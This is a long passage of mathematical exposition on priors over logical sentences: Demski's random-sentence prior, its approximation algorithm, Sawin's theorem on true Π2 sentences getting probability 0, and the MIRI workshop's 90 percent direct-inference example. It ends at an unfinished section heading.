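Demski's first theorem is that P_L obeys the laws of probability for sentences. The proof is simple because the process runs forever and every sentence has some positive weight w.

1. **The list stays consistent.** Step 3 keeps every finite stage consistent, and a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences. So a refutable sentence has probability 0.
2. **A sentence that always remains possible gets onto the list.** At each addition, its chance of being the one added is at least w, since discarding other candidates can only help it. The chance that it is still missing after k additions is at most (1 − w)ᵏ, which goes to 0.
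3. **Theorems have probability 1.** A theorem contradicts no consistent list, so it always remains possible.
4. **The list becomes a complete theory.** For any sentence A, a consistent list leaves room for A or for not-A. If A always remains possible, it gets onto the list by point 2. If the list comes to exclude A, then the list implies not-A, which from then on always remains possible and gets on instead.
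5. **If A implies B, then P_L(A) ≤ P_L(B).** Whatever contradicts B also contradicts A. So once A is on the list nothing can exclude B, and B joins it sooner or later.
6. **P_L(A) + P_L(B) = P_L(A or B) + P_L(A and B).** By the points above, "A or B" is in the finished theory exactly when at least one of A and B is, and "A and B" exactly when both are. A theory with one of the two adds 1 to each side of the equation, and a theory with both adds 2.

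All this holds with probability 1, so the runs where it fails don't affect the probabilities. If the list starts with the axioms of PA, P_L is coherent with respect to PA by the same argument.

The process thus selects a random path through the infinite tree of theories from the first section. Every consistent sentence has a probability of at least its own weight, because it may be the first one drawn, so the prior is non-dogmatic.

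### A run with two atomic sentences

Suppose the language has only six sentences: A, B, "A or B", and their negations. A and B are atomic, meaning they contain no smaller sentences, and no axiom connects them. A, not-A, B and not-B each have weight 0.2, while "A or B" and its negation each have weight 0.1.

If the process draws A first, "A or B" follows, and only B remains open. B and not-B have equal weights, so each gets half of the 0.2. If the process draws not-A first, "A or B" is equivalent to B. Drawing either one then settles B as true, and their combined weight is 0.3. Their negations settle B as false and have the same combined weight, so the 0.2 again splits evenly.

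If the first draw is "A or B", the process discards any later draw of its negation, and a repeat changes nothing. The next sentence that matters is therefore A, not-A, B or not-B, each with probability 1/4. After not-A, B must be true, and after not-B, A must be true. After a draw of A or a draw of B, the other is still equally likely to be true or false. Both sentences therefore end up true in 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 of these runs, only A in 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, and only B in 3/8.

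| First draw | Chance | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| not-A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| not-B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A or B | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| not-(A or B) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.225** | **0.2375** | **0.2375** | **0.3** |

This gives P(A) = P(B) = 0.225 + 0.2375 = 0.4625 and P(A or B) = 0.7. The law in point 6 holds, since 0.4625 + 0.4625 and 0.7 + 0.225 both equal 0.925.

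If A and B were independent fair coins, "A or B" would have probability 0.75. Its probability is lower here because drawing its negation makes both atomic sentences false, while no single sentence in this small language makes both true. In the full language, "A and B" would do that, and infinitely many other sentences would also affect the probabilities.

The table also shows that two ways of giving the prior an axiom lead to different probabilities. Conditioning on "A or B" by Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.4625/0.7, or about 0.661. Putting "A or B" on the list before the first draw gives A a probability of 1/4 + 3/8 = 0.625. Conditioning gives the higher figure because it also counts the runs that drew A first, where "A or B" follows from A.

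### The approximation algorithm

A program can't carry out step 3 exactly, but it can search for contradictions for a limited time and keep raising the limit. To estimate P_L(A), Demski's algorithm uses a counter y for samples that contain A, a counter n for samples that contain not-A, and a time limit t. All three start at 1. It then does the following:

1. Empty the list.
2. Draw a sentence from G and put it at the end of the list.
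3. Search the list for a contradiction for time t. If the search finds one, backtrack by removing the sentence just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains A or not-A.
5. Add 1 to y if the list contains A, and to n if it contains not-A.
6. Add 1 to t and return to step 1.

The current estimate is y/(n + y), which starts at 1/2. Any proof search method works if it would eventually find every proof.

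In steps 4 and 5, the printed listing mistakenly tests the last sentence drawn instead of the list. Drawing A therefore ends the sample and counts as a yes even if step 3 has just removed A. Worse, the listing never clears that last sentence, so every later sample stops immediately with the same answer as the first. Demski evidently meant the version above, since the comments in the listing refer to whether the prefix (the list so far) contains A. That version also needs a cap on the number of draws, rising with t. Without the cap, a sample might never end if the list contains a contradiction that the search finds only when A or not-A is added.

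Demski's second theorem says that y/(n + y) converges to P_L(A). The paper's proof is brief: undetected contradictions become rarer as t rises and consistent samples don't, so the consistent ones come to dominate the counts. Here it is in more detail:

- Choose a small number ε. In the exact process, A or not-A gets onto the list within some number k of draws, except with probability ε.
- Those k draws all come from some finite set of sentences, except with probability ε.
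- Only finitely many lists of at most k sentences use that set. The search finds a contradiction in each inconsistent one after some finite time.
- Once t exceeds the longest of these times, the algorithm makes the same decisions as the exact process, except with probability 2ε. Each later sample therefore contains A with a probability within 2ε of P_L(A).
- By the law of large numbers, the proportion among the later samples settles within that range. The earlier samples stay in the counters, but they make up an ever smaller share of the total.

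Since ε can be as small as we like, the estimate converges. Instead of drawing sentences at random, a program could also go through the possible sequences of sentences and add up their probabilities, so P_L is approximable in the sense defined earlier.

### Why no program can bound the error

The proof relies on "the longest of these times", which exists but which no program can compute in general. A search may run for a trillion steps without finding a contradiction in a list, then find one at the next step. Until then, the algorithm can't distinguish that list from a consistent one.

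A better analysis of the algorithm cannot supply the missing bound. Suppose the list starts with the axioms of PA, and a program could calculate, for each sentence, a time after which the error of the version without random draws stays below 1/4. Running that version until then would give every probability to within 1/4, but no program can do that for a function that is coherent with respect to PA.

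Demski had already thought about the cause in 2009. An approximation to Solomonoff's prior only adds weight, as it finds more programs that print x, but an approximation that uses theories must sometimes remove weight, because a set of axioms that has already proved something may turn out to be contradictory. Demski compares first-order logic to a computer with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its output. A theory can self-destruct only once, so for any finite number of theories the estimates eventually stop changing, but we never know whether they have stopped.

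*Current Probability Ideas* describes a different scheme, which tries to bound each probability from above and below. It gets a rough lower bound for A by collecting sequences of sentences that seem consistent and imply A, and an upper bound by doing the same for not-A. According to the post, these bounds would probably be very wide. They are also provisional, since a sequence that seems consistent may not be. This is unavoidable, because reliable lower bounds that converged for every sentence would make P_L computable.

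### What the unfinished estimates are good for

Demski regards the slow search partly as an advantage. The paper borrows Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century mathematician who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. Mathematicians took more than two centuries to show that it isn't. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, Mersenne's belief implies that 0 = 1. A prior that is coherent with respect to PA can't represent his state of mind, because it gives that belief probability 0.

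When the time limit is too short for a refutation, the approximation assigns a probability to "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" as it would to any sentence that the axioms leave open, based on how the sentence fits the connections found so far. Similarly, the estimated probability of a universal law whose proof is too long to find should still tend to rise as more instances turn out to be true. The paper adds that this "cannot be made precise without more assumptions" about the approximation.

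Theorem 2 covers only the limit, not the estimates made before a refutation is found, and this is a serious gap. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with proposing to study algorithms whose outputs converge to a coherent function, and *Logical Induction* adopts this framework, but both add conditions on the intermediate estimates.

### Comparison with priors over programs

In 2009 Demski had asked whether a prior over theories would simply be Solomonoff's prior in another notation. The 2012 paper gives a partial answer, using two ways of comparing priors:

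- P₁ **multiplicatively dominates** P₂ if there is a constant α > 0 such that P₁(x) > αP₂(x) for every x. P₁ then needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach any conclusion that P₂ reaches.
- P₁ **exponentially dominates** P₂ if there are constants α, β > 0 such that P₁(x) > αP₂(x)^β for every x. P₁ then needs at most some fixed multiple of the evidence.

Suppose one conclusion requires 20 bits of evidence under P₂ and another requires 200. Under multiplicative dominance, P₁ might require 25 and 205 bits, and under exponential dominance, 60 and 600. Two priors are equivalent in either sense if each dominates the other in that sense. Solomonoff's M is famous mainly because it multiplicatively dominates every computable distribution over sequences.

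To compare P_L with priors over bit strings, Demski turns it into one. One function symbol stands for "put a 0 in front", another for "put a 1 in front", and a constant stands for the whole sequence. The probability of the string 0011 is then the probability of the sentence "the sequence begins with 0011". Demski conjectures that this prior is exponentially equivalent to M′₂, the version that excludes self-contradicting programs, and sketches an argument for each direction.

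Demski argues that the logical prior dominates M′₂ because first-order logic can describe any computation. The length of the description grows in proportion to the length of the program. If a program of ℓ bits becomes a sentence of about cℓ bits, its weight changes from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−cℓ), the old weight raised to the power c. Demski therefore expects exponential but perhaps not multiplicative dominance.

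For the converse, a program could read an endless stream of random bits as sentences and print every pair that follows from them. If the sentences are inconsistent, the program eventually prints conflicting pairs and M′₂ discards the run. But an endless stream of random sentences contains a contradiction with probability 1, since some sentence in it will contradict itself. M′₂ would therefore discard almost every run, whereas the logical prior discards only the offending sentence and continues. Letting the stream stop after finitely many sentences would save some runs, but further argument would be needed to show that this reproduces the probabilities of P_L. The paper calls its treatment "insufficiently formal" and leaves the equivalence as a conjecture.

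### Why instances never establish a law

P_L gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, so it satisfies the strong Cournot condition. The argument in the previous section about proofs of a contradiction then shows that it violates the Gaifman condition for at least some laws. Demski concedes in the paper's conclusion that, as a result, the probability of a universal law doesn't go to 1 as the number of observed instances grows without limit.

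To keep the law's probability from approaching 1, a rival hypothesis has to predict every instance as well as the law does. It isn't enough that the process can always draw "there is a counterexample", which is consistent with any number of instances. In the earlier example with coin flips, an exception was also consistent with any number of black ravens, but the law's probability still went to 1 because a long run of black ravens was so unlikely without the law.

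A single sentence can do this. Take a law "for all x, φ(x)" and a spare predicate N, which appears neither in the law nor in the axioms. Let ψ be the conjunction of these four claims:

- N holds of 0.
- If N holds of x, it holds of x + 1.
- If N holds of x, then φ(x).
- There is an x for which φ(x) is false.

From the first two claims we can derive N(0), N(1), N(2) and so on, each in finitely many steps. The third then gives φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, so ψ implies every instance of the law. ψ also implies that the law is false, because the fourth claim contradicts it.

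Let p be the prior probability of the law and g that of ψ. The two exclude each other and both imply the first n instances, so those instances have a probability of at least p + g. By Bayes' rule,

P(law | first n instances) = p / P(first n instances) ≤ p/(p + g) ≤ 1 − g.

The bound doesn't depend on n, so no number of instances can lift the law above it.

The argument requires g to be positive, and so ψ to be consistent with the axioms on the list. Two assumptions guarantee this:

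- **The law is unprovable**, even from the axioms together with any finite number of its instances. By compactness, there is then an interpretation in which the axioms and all the instances are true but the law is false. Let N hold of 0, 1, 2, … in it and of nothing else, and all four claims of ψ are true.
- **The induction axioms don't cover N.** If they did, the first two claims would imply that N holds of everything. Then φ would hold of everything too, and ψ would contradict itself. PA's own induction axioms mention only formulas of arithmetic, so they say nothing about a new predicate.

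Extending induction to all predicates would rule out ψ, but it wouldn't solve the problem for every law. One example is "all ravens are black", where the ravens are numbered and the axioms leave their colours open. A rival hypothesis is "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and raven x is black exactly when x encodes no such proof". By the same reasoning about proofs of a contradiction, this sentence is consistent if PA is, but together with PA it implies that raven 0 is black, raven 1 is black and so on, and also that some raven is not black.

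The effect may be small. ψ is much longer than the law and so has a lower weight, although other sentences that imply it can add to its probability. With p = 0.01 and g = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.99. The effect on prediction is even smaller. The probability of the first n instances falls as n grows but never goes below p + g, so the ratio of successive values tends to 1. After enough black ravens, the prior therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the next one being black, even though the probability of the law does not approach 1.

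Laws of arithmetic fare worse. If the list starts with PA and Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves every instance of it, so each instance has probability 1 from the start and observing it changes nothing. If PA can't prove the conjecture itself, the conjecture's probability stays fixed at a value below 1 by at least the weight of its negation. Observing instances can then raise only the algorithm's unfinished estimates of that probability, and only before the algorithm has verified those instances.

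Demski writes that this "fits with the semantics of first-order logic" but seems undesirable in other cases. First-order axioms can't restrict the numbers to 0, 1, 2, and so on. They always allow interpretations with extra, unnamed objects, like the second chain in the previous section, so someone who has only the axioms is right to reserve some probability for an unnamed exception.

For the natural numbers, it is a mistake to doubt a law when all its named instances hold, because every natural number has a name. But no set of first-order sentences expresses the fact that there are no other objects, so the process can never draw sentences that would remove the doubt.

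## Sawin and Demski: certainty about true Π1 sentences forces errors about Π2 sentences

The July 2013 workshop where participants rejected the Gaifman condition ran for a week in Berkeley. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists eight participants, including Will Sawin of Princeton and Marcello Herreshoff of Google, and names Demski's prior as a main topic. Demski looked for a prior between his own, which a program can approximate, and that of Hutter and colleagues, which becomes certain of every true law of arithmetic.

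The compromise was to require only Π1 convergence, which means that the prior gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. If the prior is coherent with respect to PA, this is the same as the Gaifman condition restricted to laws whose instances a program can check, because PA proves every instance of a true law of this kind. For example, Goldbach's conjecture would get probability 1 if it is true. The condition doesn't directly constrain the probability of the twin prime conjecture, which is a Π2 sentence.

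The compromise had a reasonable chance of working. The argument against the full Gaifman condition needs every level of quantifiers, while the compromise covers only the first, and a program can converge to the truth about every Π1 sentence.

### Why Demski wanted it

"These axioms are consistent" is a Π1 sentence for any axioms that a program can list, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from them. If PA is consistent, it can't prove "PA is consistent", but a prior with Π1 convergence would give that sentence probability 1. It would do the same for the consistency of PA plus that sentence, and for the consistency of every other consistent system. A reasoner who started with PA could thus gradually accept stronger axioms.

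This mattered to MIRI because the workshop's other main topic was the Löbian obstacle. A program that reasons in a consistent formal system can't prove within it that everything the system proves is true, so it has trouble justifying trust in a successor that uses the same system.

Demski also noticed that Π1 convergence gives a prior correct bounds on its own probabilities. Let M_n(S) be the computed estimate for a sentence S at stage n, and suppose that the estimates converge to 0.37. Then this Σ2 sentence is true:

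There is a stage x such that, for all y > x, M_y(S) is between 0.36 and 0.38.

Some stage, say 8,000, makes the Σ2 sentence true. "For all y > 8,000, M_y(S) is between 0.36 and 0.38" is then a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies the Σ2 sentence, which therefore has probability 1 too. The result resembles a reflection principle that Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2013, which requires a prior to give probability 1 to every true statement that one of its probabilities lies strictly between two given fractions. The converse can fail, since a false bound may also have probability 1.

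One drawback of Π1 convergence was clear from the start. If PA is consistent, the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is false, but PA doesn't refute it. Π1 convergence gives this sentence probability 0, so the prior is dogmatic. *Logical Induction* includes a related requirement, that every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should have a positive probability, and credits Demski's 2012 paper with the first formal statement of it. PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is such a theory, so Demski was proposing to give up this property of the random-sentence prior.

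### The theorem

Sawin found a further cost. In the terms used here, the theorem is:

Let P be approximable and coherent with respect to PA. If P gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, it gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence.

The proof compares two ways of describing the true Π2 sentences.

1. **True Σ2 sentences have probability 1.** If "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)" is true, some number k is an example. "For all y, φ(k, y)" is then a true Π1 sentence with probability 1, and it implies the Σ2 sentence.
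2. **False Π2 sentences have probability 0.** The negation of a false Π2 sentence is a true Σ2 sentence, which has probability 1 by the first step.
3. **"P(φ) is positive" is a Σ2 statement.** It is equivalent to "there is a k such that for all n ≥ k, M_n(φ) > 1/k". If the limit is positive, a large enough k will do. If there is such a k, the limit is at least 1/k.
4. **Suppose every true Π2 sentence had positive probability.** By the second step, a Π2 sentence would then be true exactly when its probability is positive. A Σ2 formula would therefore pick out the true Π2 sentences.
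5. **No Σ2 formula can do that.** Gödel's technique gives a Π2 sentence D that is equivalent to "the formula does not hold of D". If D is true, the formula doesn't hold of it, although it should hold of every true Π2 sentence. If D is false, the formula holds of it, although it should hold only of true ones.

Some true Π2 sentence must therefore have probability 0.

MIRI's descriptions of the result differ slightly. The abstract it published in December 2014 refers to "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π2 sentences and assumes "some plausible coherence properties", without listing them. Its list of workshops says that true Π2 sentences can get "zero limiting probabilities". Under the full definition of coherence, the proof gives the stronger conclusion, a limiting probability of 0.

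### A program that halts on every input

"Program q halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence, since it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which q stops. For any prior that meets the theorem's conditions, one can write a program q for which this sentence is true but has probability 0 under that prior.

Let T be the sentence "q halts on every input". A standard technique lets the program q use its own text, and therefore T. Given an input k ≥ 1, q computes the estimates M_k(T), M_{k+1}(T), M_{k+2}(T) and so on, and halts as soon as it finds one that is at most 1/k.

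Suppose q never halts on some input k. Then all the estimates from stage k on are above 1/k, so P(T) is at least 1/k. But T is then false, and false Π2 sentences have probability 0. This is a contradiction, so q halts on every input and T is true.

So for every k, some estimate from stage k or later is at most 1/k. The estimates converge, so their limit P(T) is 0. If q used the threshold 1/1000 for every input instead of 1/k, the same argument would show only that P(T) is at most 1/1000. That version matches the wording "arbitrarily low". Both versions of q are short if the program for the estimates is short, because each adds only a few instructions to it.

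The prior also gives probability 1 to "q halts on input k" for each particular k, because PA proves it. But it gives probability 1 to "q fails to halt on some input", although no such input exists. The random-sentence prior, by contrast, only leaves some probability for an unnamed exception to a law.

### How serious the errors are

Demski regarded this as a severe problem. Probabilities about mathematics are meant to let a reasoner who lacks a proof be partly right, but a probability of 0 for a true sentence is completely wrong, and Bayes' rule can't correct it later.

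Some of the errors seemed tolerable to Demski, though, because T is a sentence about the prior's own estimates, and any method of assigning probabilities will have trouble with some such sentences. Demski was unsure how many other errors there would be.

The proof of the theorem gives part of the answer. Suppose a program, even one with a halting oracle, could list all the true Π2 sentences that have probability 0. Then "this sentence is on the list or has positive probability" would be a Σ2 description of the true Π2 sentences, which step 5 rules out. So no such program can list all these errors, and there must be infinitely many of them, because a program could list any finite number. They also can't all be sentences like T, built by a known recipe from the program for the estimates, because a program could list those.

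### Why no prior meets the conditions

A variation on T shows that the compromise fails more completely than the theorem suggests. Take any P that is approximable and coherent with respect to PA, without assuming Π1 convergence. For a sentence G, call a stage settled if no later estimate for G differs from the estimate at that stage by more than 1/4. Because the estimates converge, there are settled stages. Now use Gödel's technique to choose G so that PA proves it equivalent to

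"There is a first settled stage, and the estimate for G at that stage is below 1/2."

Suppose the first settled stage is in fact stage 5,000, and let H be the sentence "stage 5,000 is settled". H is true, and it is a Π1 sentence because it means that all later estimates stay within 1/4 of a number that a program can compute. PA can prove that none of the earlier stages is settled, since each has a later estimate that is too far away. PA can also compute the estimate at stage 5,000. Given H, it can therefore prove or refute G.

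- If the estimate at stage 5,000 is 0.3, H implies G. But later estimates never exceed 0.55, so P(G) is at most 0.55, and P(H) can't be higher than P(G).
- If the estimate is 0.8, H implies not-G. Later estimates never fall below 0.55, so P(not-G) is at most 0.45, and P(H) can't be higher than that.

Whatever the estimate is, P(H) is at most 3/4. Reducing the margin of 1/4 in the definition of "settled" brings this limit arbitrarily close to 1/2. Every approximable prior that is coherent with respect to PA therefore gives some true Π1 sentence a probability well below 1.

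So no prior satisfies all the conditions of Sawin's theorem in the form above. The theorem is true only because these conditions contradict each other, so one can't choose such a prior and tolerate its errors. The abstract's "plausible coherence properties" could be weaker than full coherence, but the new argument doesn't need full coherence either. It requires only that a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that PA proves implies it, and that P(G) and P(not-G) add up to at most 1.

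A lemma of Mercier and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They show how to compute a complete theory from any coherent function by following a path through the tree of theories, taking only branches with positive probability. Under Π1 convergence, this theory would contain every true Π1 sentence. If the function were also approximable, a program with a halting oracle could decide which sentences the theory contains. But the proof that no program separates the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences also works for programs with a halting oracle, once all true Π1 sentences are added to the axioms.

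The algorithm in *Logical Induction* must also assign some true Π1 sentence a limiting probability below 1, because its estimates converge to a coherent function.

### Whether the result was new

The draft circulated privately at first. In August 2013, Demski explained in Laurent's thread that the group had been "unsure of whether the result was new". One suggestion was that it might be a special case of a theorem in Gaifman and Snir's 1982 paper. Demski and Alex Mennen, who had looked at the paper, both thought it probably wasn't.

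There is good reason to agree with them. Gaifman and Snir take the truths of arithmetic as given and ask how hard it is to compute the probabilities of simple statements about individual cases, while Sawin's theorem is about the probabilities of arithmetical sentences themselves.

*Logical Induction* cites Sawin and Demski's report for the claim that no program can approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues. The claim follows from the theorem because this prior, given the Peano axioms, makes no errors about Π1 or Π2 sentences.

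### Ways to weaken coherence

Demski's preferred response was to require less than full coherence. The usual argument for coherence is that if a person's odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer bets that the person considers fair but that together lose them money whatever happens. This assumes that every bet is eventually settled, and a bet on the twin prime conjecture might never be.

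Intuitionistic probability comes from a version of the argument that allows for bets that never pay off. P(A) and P(not-A) may then add up to less than 1, with the remainder left for the case where nobody ever settles the question. A probability of 0 for "q halts on every input" would no longer imply certainty that q fails somewhere, so it could express a refusal to commit instead of an error. This approach gives up the rule that "A or not-A" always has probability 1.

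But gaps alone don't make Π1 convergence possible, because the argument about G works even if P(G) and P(not-G) add up to less than 1. At least one more condition must be dropped, such as the requirement that the estimates for every sentence converge.

Herreshoff's workshop proposal does this with what seems like a small change to the random-sentence prior. The process draws only Π1 sentences and keeps those consistent with what it already has. A sentence's probability is the chance that the resulting theory proves it.

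If the list starts with PA, the outcome doesn't depend on the draws. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so the process discards the false ones. A true Π1 sentence never contradicts PA and other true sentences, so the process keeps it. The final theory consists of PA, all the true Π1 sentences and whatever follows from them. A sentence has probability 1 if this theory proves it and 0 otherwise, so when the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, both the sentence and its negation get 0.

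This keeps what Demski wanted from Π1 convergence. The theory proves the consistency of every consistent system and all true Σ2 sentences, including the true bounds on limiting probabilities. A program can produce the estimates by going through proofs from PA plus finitely many Π1 sentences. For a sentence A, it uses the first proof of A or of not-A whose extra axioms have no known counterexample, and answers 1 if the proof is of A and 0 if it is of not-A. If the theory proves or refutes A, the program eventually discards every earlier proof that relies on a false axiom, and its answers settle on the right value.

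For other sentences, the answers may switch between 1 and 0 forever. One example is the sentence T for this program's own estimates. T is true, but its estimate keeps returning to 0, and the theory neither proves nor refutes it. A broader drawback is that no sentence has a final probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the prior no longer expresses any degree of belief about questions that the theory leaves open. Demski thought the proposal was probably too limiting, but hoped that some milder version would keep its advantages.

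Mercier and colleagues suggest a different weakening, in which a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B must give B probability 1, but doesn't have to be certain of every theorem of PA. This would block both Sawin's argument and the one about G, because certainty about a Π1 sentence would no longer automatically extend to everything PA can prove from it. But the reasoner might then remain uncertain of a theorem even with unlimited time to find the proof.

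## The 90 percent example: a known frequency that the random-sentence prior misuses

Sawin's theorem and the dispute over the Gaifman condition both concern inferring a law from its instances. In December 2013, participants at another MIRI workshop studied the opposite inference, from a known frequency to a single case. They found that the random-sentence prior seems to get this inference wrong, even in an example with a finite range of numbers.

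The workshop ran in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December. MIRI lists thirteen participants, including Christiano, Sawin, Fallenstein, the mathematician John Baez and Jeremy Hahn of Harvard, but not Demski. During the week and just after it, they wrote seven short notes, which Fallenstein introduced in a post, *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Hahn wrote the note about priors, which describes work by Christiano, himself and others.

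### Four criteria for a good prior

Hahn imagines a mathematician with a finite memory, who considers only some set S of sentences. As in Gaifman's 2004 proposal, coherence applies only within S and leaves many functions to choose from. The participants settled on four further properties that they wanted:

1. A program can compute the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
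2. As S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities converge to a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences joined S.
3. A sentence φ has a probability of at least μ(φ), which is 2 to the power of minus its length, unless coherence forces the probability to be 0.
4. After conditioning on a statement such as "90% of φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true", each particular φ(c) has a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

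Hahn considers Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory of the earlier ones. Its adaptation to a finite set S draws sentences only from S and stops when those drawn settle all the others. Hahn says this version clearly has the second and third properties. It only partly has the first, because a program can compute the probabilities but probably not quickly, and nobody knew a fast way to approximate the updates.

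The workshop participants spent most of their discussion of priors on the fourth property, which they found hard to state precisely. Christiano was the first to point out that Demski's prior seems to lack it.

### Generalising and specialising

In the discussion below Fallenstein's post, Hahn separated two steps that are easy to confuse. A reasoner generalises when it sees many values of φ and concludes that φ holds for 90% of numbers. It specialises when it already knows the 90% figure and has to decide how much to believe φ(994543). Hahn thought that most proposals of the time, including Demski's, could generalise. (Demski's can, within the limit described earlier: instances raise the probability of a law but may never bring it close to 1.)

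Specialising looks simple by comparison, and people do it all the time. If 30% of the men in a town smoke, and we know only that Karl is a man from that town, we give "Karl smokes" a probability of 0.3. Philosophers call this direct inference. It gets harder when Karl belongs to several groups with different rates, and a mathematical sentence always belongs to many groups. The sentence φ(994543) is an instance of φ, but it is also a sentence about an odd number and a sentence containing a six-digit number. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* later described the same task, also with a base rate of 90%, and noted that part of the problem is working out which claims count as similar.

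### The example

Suppose no axiom mentions the predicate φ, so the atomic sentences φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on have no logical connection to each other. Suppose also that every sentence has the same weight as its negation. Then the process is as likely to draw φ(n) as not-φ(n), and each has probability 1/2.

Now the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the sentences φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(10¹⁰⁰) are true. According to Hahn, when the process has to respect this statement, it draws the instances one by one, and at first each draw amounts to a fair coin flip. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ instances, about 10⁹⁹ have come out false. The statement allows no more false instances, so the process has to make the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ true.

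If the process drew the instances in a uniformly random order, each would have a 20% chance of being among the coin flips and an 80% chance of being among the rest, so its probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, matching the known frequency. But the process tends to draw short sentences first. Most numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ take about a hundred digits to write, so φ(7) almost certainly comes up long before the false instances run out, and its probability stays at about 0.5.

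The same happens with some very large numbers. Hahn's example is

c = ⌊7^(7^(7^7)) · π⌋ mod 10¹⁰⁰,

which means multiplying π by an enormous power of 7, dropping everything after the decimal point and keeping the last hundred digits. Nobody can carry out this calculation, and nothing connects the result with φ. It might as well be a hundred-digit number picked at random, so 0.9 seems the right probability for φ(c). But the formula for c is short. The process therefore draws φ(c) early too, and gives it about 0.5.

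Most of the 10¹⁰⁰ instances don't have this problem. Given the 90 percent statement, the expected number of true instances is 0.9 × 10¹⁰⁰, so coherence alone forces the instances' average probability to be 0.9. Only instances with short descriptions fall well below that, and they are few, since with a ten-character alphabet, descriptions of up to 50 characters can pick out only about one in 10⁵⁰ of the numbers. But any number that a person or a program is likely to ask about has a short description.

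Hahn writes that the scheme is "extremely confident that short statements are counterexamples" to statistical trends. This is a fair description of a group of such statements, though it sounds too strong for a single statement with probability 0.5. Among a thousand short instances, the reasoner should expect about 100 exceptions. If the coin flips are independent, the expected number under the prior is about 500, and the probability of fewer than 400 is almost zero.

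### Does the note condition correctly?

A commenter on Fallenstein's post objected that the note gets the conditioning wrong. Under Demski's definition, one runs the process without the 90 percent statement and then discards the runs in which the statement is false. Hahn instead describes imposing the statement from the start, which can give different probabilities, as in the earlier example with two atomic sentences.

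The commenter's example has three atomic sentences, a, b and c, and the statement q, "exactly one of a, b and c is true". Three fair coin flips give eight combinations of truth values, each with probability 1/8. Three of these satisfy q, and a is true in one of those three, so P(a given q) = 1/3, and the same goes for b and c. Imposing q from the start instead makes a true half the time, because the process still flips a fair coin for it. By the same reasoning, correct conditioning in the large example treats all 10¹⁰⁰ instances alike and gives each a probability of 0.9.

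Hahn admitted to having written the note in a hurry, but answered that the commenter had left something out. The statement q is itself a sentence, so the process can draw it, or its negation, before it has settled all the atoms. Suppose that a and q are short and b and c are long, so that the process settles them in the order a, q, b, c:

- Half the runs make a true. Since q is still open, half of these make q true as well, and b and c must then be false. These runs have a total probability of 1/4.
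- The other half make a false. Again half of these make q true, so exactly one of b and c must be true, and a coin flip for b determines which. The two outcomes have a probability of 1/8 each.

So q has probability 1/2. Conditioning on it correctly gives a a probability of (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and gives b and c (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4 each. Here are the results for all four positions of q:

| Order | P(q) | P(a given q) | P(b given q) | P(c given q) |
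|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, q | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, b, q, c | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, q, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| q, a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The commenter is right about how to condition and about the answer when q comes late. But when q comes early, the first atom's probability stays at 1/2 even under correct conditioning.

If the process first settles every instance by a fair coin flip, the 90 percent statement is almost never true. Even with only 100 instances, the probability that exactly 90 are true is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and with the 10¹⁰⁰ instances of the large example it is far smaller. If the process reaches the statement while most instances are still open, it is as likely to add the statement as its negation. Conditioning on the statement therefore removes practically all the runs that the commenter's calculation describes and keeps runs that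 drew the statement early. In those runs, fair coin flips settle φ(7) and φ(c), whether they come before the statement or soon after it. Hahn's figure of 0.5 would be correct if the instances and the statement were the only sentences that mattered.

### Removing the preference for short sentences

Since the trouble comes from drawing short sentences first, another commenter suggested drawing sentences from S with equal probability. If S contains every instance, the order of the instances is then uniformly random, and each gets probability 0.9. Demski replied that such a prior no longer prefers simple theories, which to some extent "defeats the whole point" of having it. The prior also fails the third criterion, because the chance of drawing any particular sentence first shrinks towards 0 as S grows.

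A related idea is to skip drawing sentences and instead choose uniformly at random among the consistent combinations of truth values for all of S. One of the workshop's participants replied that the probabilities would then depend heavily on what S contains and wouldn't converge as S grows. For example, if S contains a law and k instances that the law implies, only one consistent combination makes the law true and 2ᵏ make it false, so the law has probability 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). That probability is 1/3 with one instance in S and 1/1025 with ten, although adding instances to S teaches the reasoner nothing about the law.

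### Demski's defence

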